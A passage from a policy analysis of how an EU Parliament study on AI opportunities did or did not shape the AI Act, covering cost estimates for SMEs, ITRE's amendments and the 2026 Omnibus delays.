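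The Commission expected compliance to make AI projects more expensive and greater trust to increase demand. It said the law's effect on innovation would depend on the balance between the two, but it gave figures only for the costs. It estimated that investment in AI in the EU could reach €65 billion in 2025 and that compliance would cost 4–5% of that, or about €3 billion, if the law covered all AI. It then assumed that only 5–15% of applications would be high-risk, which reduced the estimate to between €100 million and €500 million. Verification would add around €100 million.

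The 5–15% estimate was close to a guess, since legislators had not yet decided which uses would count as high-risk. Voss (2022), a member of the Parliament, pointed out that the Commission's own supporting study had assumed 10% while describing the real share as unknown. At 30%, the same method gives a compliance cost of roughly €900 million.

The question on SMEs is the most revealing, provided that it covers the costs of the law. Besides the Commission's figures, there is an important one from CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the supporting study:

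| Cost | Estimate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Data, documentation and information for users | €6,000–7,000 per system | Supplier |
| Outside check of the documents, where required | €3,000–7,500 per system | Supplier |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | User |
| New quality management system (CEPS) | €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | Supplier that has none |

A quality management system is a set of documented procedures for controlling how a company designs and tests its products. The proposal required every supplier of high-risk AI to have one, but the Commission's estimates left out the cost of setting it up. *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* (Haataja and Bryson, 2021) notes that the Commission excluded some of the costs in its own supporting study.

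ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports the Commission staff's explanation that most companies making AI already have a quality system, so counting its cost would be misleading. That is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but much less so for a start-up selling recruitment software. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank behind many of the study's international comparisons, claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one product. CEPS called this figure too high and stressed that only firms without a quality system would bear the full cost of setting one up.

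Even the lower CEPS estimate is more than the €174,000 in value that an average SME adds in a year, by the Commission's figures. The Commission compared that €174,000 only with the €6,000–7,000 cost of basic compliance. In March 2021 the Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved a revised draft but complained that it still did not "clearly justify the presented cost levels". That made it hard to judge whether the costs would keep SMEs out of the market. In the published version, the Commission writes on one page that the requirements would not create a barrier to entry for SMEs, and on the next that they might discourage some from entering certain markets.

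By this point a member of ITRE would know where the assessment was weak, but not whether to support the law. Thirteen of the 15 questions begin with "to what extent", "how far" or "to what degree", and the study provides no scale for the answers. Two members could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a €200,000 quality system is too much to ask of a start-up if it stops recruitment software from discriminating against women.

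Eager and colleagues present the checklist only as an "initial set of questions" and a possible "springboard" for assessing trade-offs, and it is reasonable to leave the weights to elected politicians. But CSES could have told ITRE what evidence to demand, such as the cost for a firm with ten employees, or the total cost if twice as many systems turn out to be high-risk. None of the questions covers who will enforce the law, although the Commission thought that each member state might need between one and 25 full-time staff to do it.

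## What did the committee do with the study as the AI Act was prepared?

No document from ITRE or any other committee is known to cite "Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence". CSES may well have presented the study to ITRE in 2020, as contractors usually do, but no record of this is known. A full search of ITRE's agendas and minutes, and of the source lists in other committees' reports, could still find evidence of either. The clearest known case of the Parliament reusing the study is the German web page that repeated its productivity forecast.

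Members rarely give sources for their amendments, so the lack of a citation doesn't prove that nobody read the study. Some of its ideas reappear in later texts, but most of these were common in Brussels before June 2020, and several have a more likely source than the study.

### The Parliament asks for a law

In October 2020, four months after the study came out, the Parliament adopted three resolutions on AI, covering ethics, intellectual property and liability, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The ethics resolution passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's files. In it, members asked for a comprehensive law on AI, with compulsory assessment of high-risk systems and a European certificate for those that passed. The previous Parliament had urged caution about this kind of law in early 2019.

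The study probably had little to do with the change. Members of the Culture and Education Committee were already tabling amendments in April 2020. Seven committees gave opinions on the file, and ITRE is not known to have been one of them. All seven opinions have lower document numbers than the study, and the Parliament numbers its documents roughly in order, so the committees had probably started work before the study appeared. The resolution also made part of the CSES checklist out of date. One of the checklist's questions was whether a law on AI was necessary, and the Parliament had answered yes six months before the Commission proposed one.

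Nine committees gave opinions on a second file, about the digital single market and AI for consumers. The Parliament adopted that resolution in 2021 by 571 votes to 17, with 105 abstentions. This time the dates would have allowed members to use the study. In December 2020, according to Parltrack, a member of the Legal Affairs Committee proposed that the Commission carry out a "fitness check for SMEs" before publishing legislation, and that it keep burdens low partly by developing standards. CSES could have written that amendment, but so could almost any member who cared about small firms, and nothing connects it to the study.

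The study had suggested a special committee, which the Parliament was already setting up and which became known as AIDA. According to Niestadt (2022), its task was to investigate the problems AI raises and analyse the technology's impact on the EU economy. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, wrote the committee's final report, and the full Parliament adopted the resulting resolution in 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

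Much of the resolution reads like a summary of the study. According to the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, an official summary, members believed the EU had "so far lagged behind" China and the United States. They wanted more money for the Digital Europe Programme and less paperwork for SMEs. They also endorsed the Commission's goal of having 75% of European businesses use cloud computing, big data and AI by 2030, whereas CSES had set no adoption targets.

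But ITRE and the Commission had been worrying about the same race since 2018, and AIDA had other evidence. The summary's headline forecast, that AI will add more than €11 trillion to the global economy by 2030, is not the study's. AIDA's sources also include a July 2020 Commission survey of how European enterprises use AI (European Parliament, 2022). That survey was a much better basis for judging adoption than the three-country estimate CSES had relied on a month earlier.

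### ITRE's part in the AI Act

After the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the committees spent seven months arguing over who should handle it, a month longer than they had spent on Fox's report in 2018. In December, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees would share the lead.

ITRE became an "associated committee", which gave it more power than an ordinary committee opinion would have. *KI-VO* (2023), an overview by the law firm Taylor Wessing, shows that ITRE had exclusive competence over Article 15 of the proposal, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 55, on support for SMEs and start-ups. Under the Parliament's rules, the lead committees were supposed to accept ITRE's amendments on these matters without a vote, but they could reject its other amendments.

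Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian centre-right member, drafted the opinion. ITRE adopted it on 14 June 2022 by 61 votes to 2; both votes against came from the Left group. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) contains 83 amendments but no list of sources and no reference to the study.

Maydell began by welcoming the Commission's "horizontal risk-based approach". ITRE had by then accepted the horizontal law, which CSES had neither backed nor opposed, and concentrated on making it easier to comply with.

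| Subject | What ITRE proposed | Is it in the study? | Is it in the 2024 law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A "machine-based system", instead of software built with listed techniques | Not in the checklist | Yes, in similar words |
| SMEs and start-ups | Lower fees, better advice, regular checks of compliance costs | Yes, as a general concern | Mostly, though the cost checks are only in the preamble |
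| Regulatory sandboxes | An EU-wide programme, with national sandboxes compulsory later | Not a main recommendation | Compulsory national sandboxes, without ITRE's programme |
| Standards | Help for SMEs to take part, and attention to fundamental rights | Partly, as a way to update product law | Partly |
| Accuracy | National measurement bodies to help work out how to test it | Not in the checklist | Yes, in a weaker form |
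| Cybersecurity | A longer list of attacks to guard against | Only as a general concern | Yes, almost word for word |

ITRE's clearest success in shaping the law's wording was on cybersecurity, an area where it had exclusive power but the study offered it very little. The Commission had named attacks such as "data poisoning" (corrupting the data a system learns from). ITRE added "model poisoning" (tampering with ready-made components used in training) and "confidentiality attacks". Both are in Article 15 of the final law.

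Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell's opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022) reported that the new definition of AI followed the OECD's. CSES had interviewed three people from the OECD, but the definition was already published, so ITRE didn't need CSES's help to find it.

The study and the opinion agree most on SMEs. This may not be due to the study, since the Commission's proposal already had an article on small firms and looking after them is part of ITRE's job. ITRE also went further than the checklist by asking the Commission to assess regularly what certification and compliance cost SMEs, a question CSES had not asked clearly.

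In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests a new system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The Commission included sandboxes in its proposal, and the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes* notes that the Parliament had called for them in several resolutions. Librestories' *Regulatory Sandboxes for AI* criticises the Parliament's later text for assuming that advice on compliance produces innovation, when companies have bigger problems, such as finding investment, data and places to test. This criticism is closer to what CSES found in 2020 than ITRE's enthusiasm for sandboxes.

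### Following one paragraph through the Parliament

The opinion most resembles the study in a paragraph it proposed for the preamble, which lists the obstacles to digital transformation: too few skilled workers, too little investment, worries about cybersecurity and a gap between large companies and SMEs. The lead committees put this paragraph almost unchanged into their report, which the European Parliament (2023) published that May, but it isn't in the final law.

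Another of ITRE's paragraphs called for the law to provide a predictable environment for low-risk industrial AI, so that companies could use it to meet climate targets. A similar paragraph appears in the lead committees' report. The idea's origin is hard to trace despite the similar wording, which at first suggests that ITRE was the source.

But Voss had tabled his own version, dated the day before ITRE's vote, with the lead committees. Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2021/0106(COD)* has the text, in which European companies "should seek to utilise all available technological advancements". The 2023 report has the same words, whereas ITRE had written that companies "should be encouraged to utilise" them. The lead committees therefore probably worked from Voss's version. His version and ITRE's are so alike that one must have been copied from the other, or both from a third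 text, perhaps an industry group's. Since even a nearly identical paragraph is hard to trace, a shared concern about SMEs is no evidence that ITRE used the study.

### The objection from fundamental rights

Members disagreed about the law's main purpose, which the Commission had described as improving the internal market. Juan Fernando López Aguilar, the Spanish socialist who chaired the Civil Liberties Committee, wanted it to be protecting fundamental rights, health, safety and the environment, according to Parltrack's *279 Amendments of Juan Fernando LÓPEZ AGUILAR related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Morten Løkkegaard, a Danish liberal, wanted to keep the market first and have the law work "without hindering the innovation", according to Parltrack's *277 Amendments of Morten LØKKEGAARD related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The Parliament's 2023 text put trustworthy AI and the protection of rights ahead of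 the market. The final law puts the market first again, followed by these two aims.

ITRE's draft had drawn criticism early. Table.Media's *AI* (2022) carried the headline that the committee's rapporteur "wants to weaken requirements". That was a fair description of the draft's position on data. The Commission wanted the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", whereas ITRE asked developers only for their "best possible efforts". Under ITRE's version, someone could still lose a job offer because of bad data, even if the developer had tried hard. But hardly any large dataset is free of errors, so the Commission's version might have been impossible to obey. The final law compromises by requiring data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible".

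Maydell (2022), in *The best way to regulate artificial intelligence?*, defended the law as a balance between freedom and supervision that would help AI spread while keeping it safe. Parts of her committee's text were less lenient. ITRE wanted organisations to register each high-risk use of AI in an EU database, and it asked developers to pay particular attention to bias affecting women, children and vulnerable groups. All the Greens who voted supported the text.

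Under the Commission's definition, a part of a machine was a safety component if it had a safety function *or* if its failure endangered people. The committee wanted to change "or" to "and", which would have taken some dangerous parts out of the high-risk category. The 2024 law kept "or".

### General-purpose models and the retreat on machinery

CSES had barely covered general-purpose models in 2020, and none of ITRE's 83 amendments set rules for them two years later, five months before ChatGPT came out. Other parts of the Parliament and the Council added a chapter on these models before negotiators agreed the final text in December 2023. The chapter has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission had still not requested harmonised standards for the models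 and was pointing companies to a code of practice instead.

In 2025 ITRE returned to digital sovereignty, drawing up an own-initiative report on European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure. CSES had not addressed the conflict between sovereignty and fast adoption of AI.

ITRE has stayed in a supporting role on the AI Act itself. When the Commission proposed to amend the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the committees again disputed who should lead. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, reported that the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees had kept the lead. The Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the new rules came into force on 27 July.

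The Omnibus delays most duties for high-risk AI, which were due to apply from August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Member states also have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

Legislators postponed the law partly because the harmonised standards weren't ready. Manufacturers had preferred standards to new legislation, but the standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025 and then a second one of August 2025. The first standard, which covers quality management systems, came out only in October 2026. The Commission had left the cost of setting up these systems out of its 2021 estimates.

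Manufacturers did better on machinery, the study's example of the choice between a horizontal law and product rules. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the AI Act no longer applies directly to products under the Machinery Regulation. Instead, the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. This is much closer to the sectoral approach of 2019 than to the law ITRE welcomed in 2022. But the change came six years after the study, and late standards and complaints about overlapping rules are enough to explain it.

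Trade unionists, whom CSES had not interviewed, are unhappy with the result. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose emergency brake doesn't engage because its AI fails to recognise a person. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI Act's safeguards into the machinery rules. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee. They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category. The "and" that ITRE proposed in 2022 would also have narrowed the definition.

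Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism. She argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus does not solve this problem. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time.
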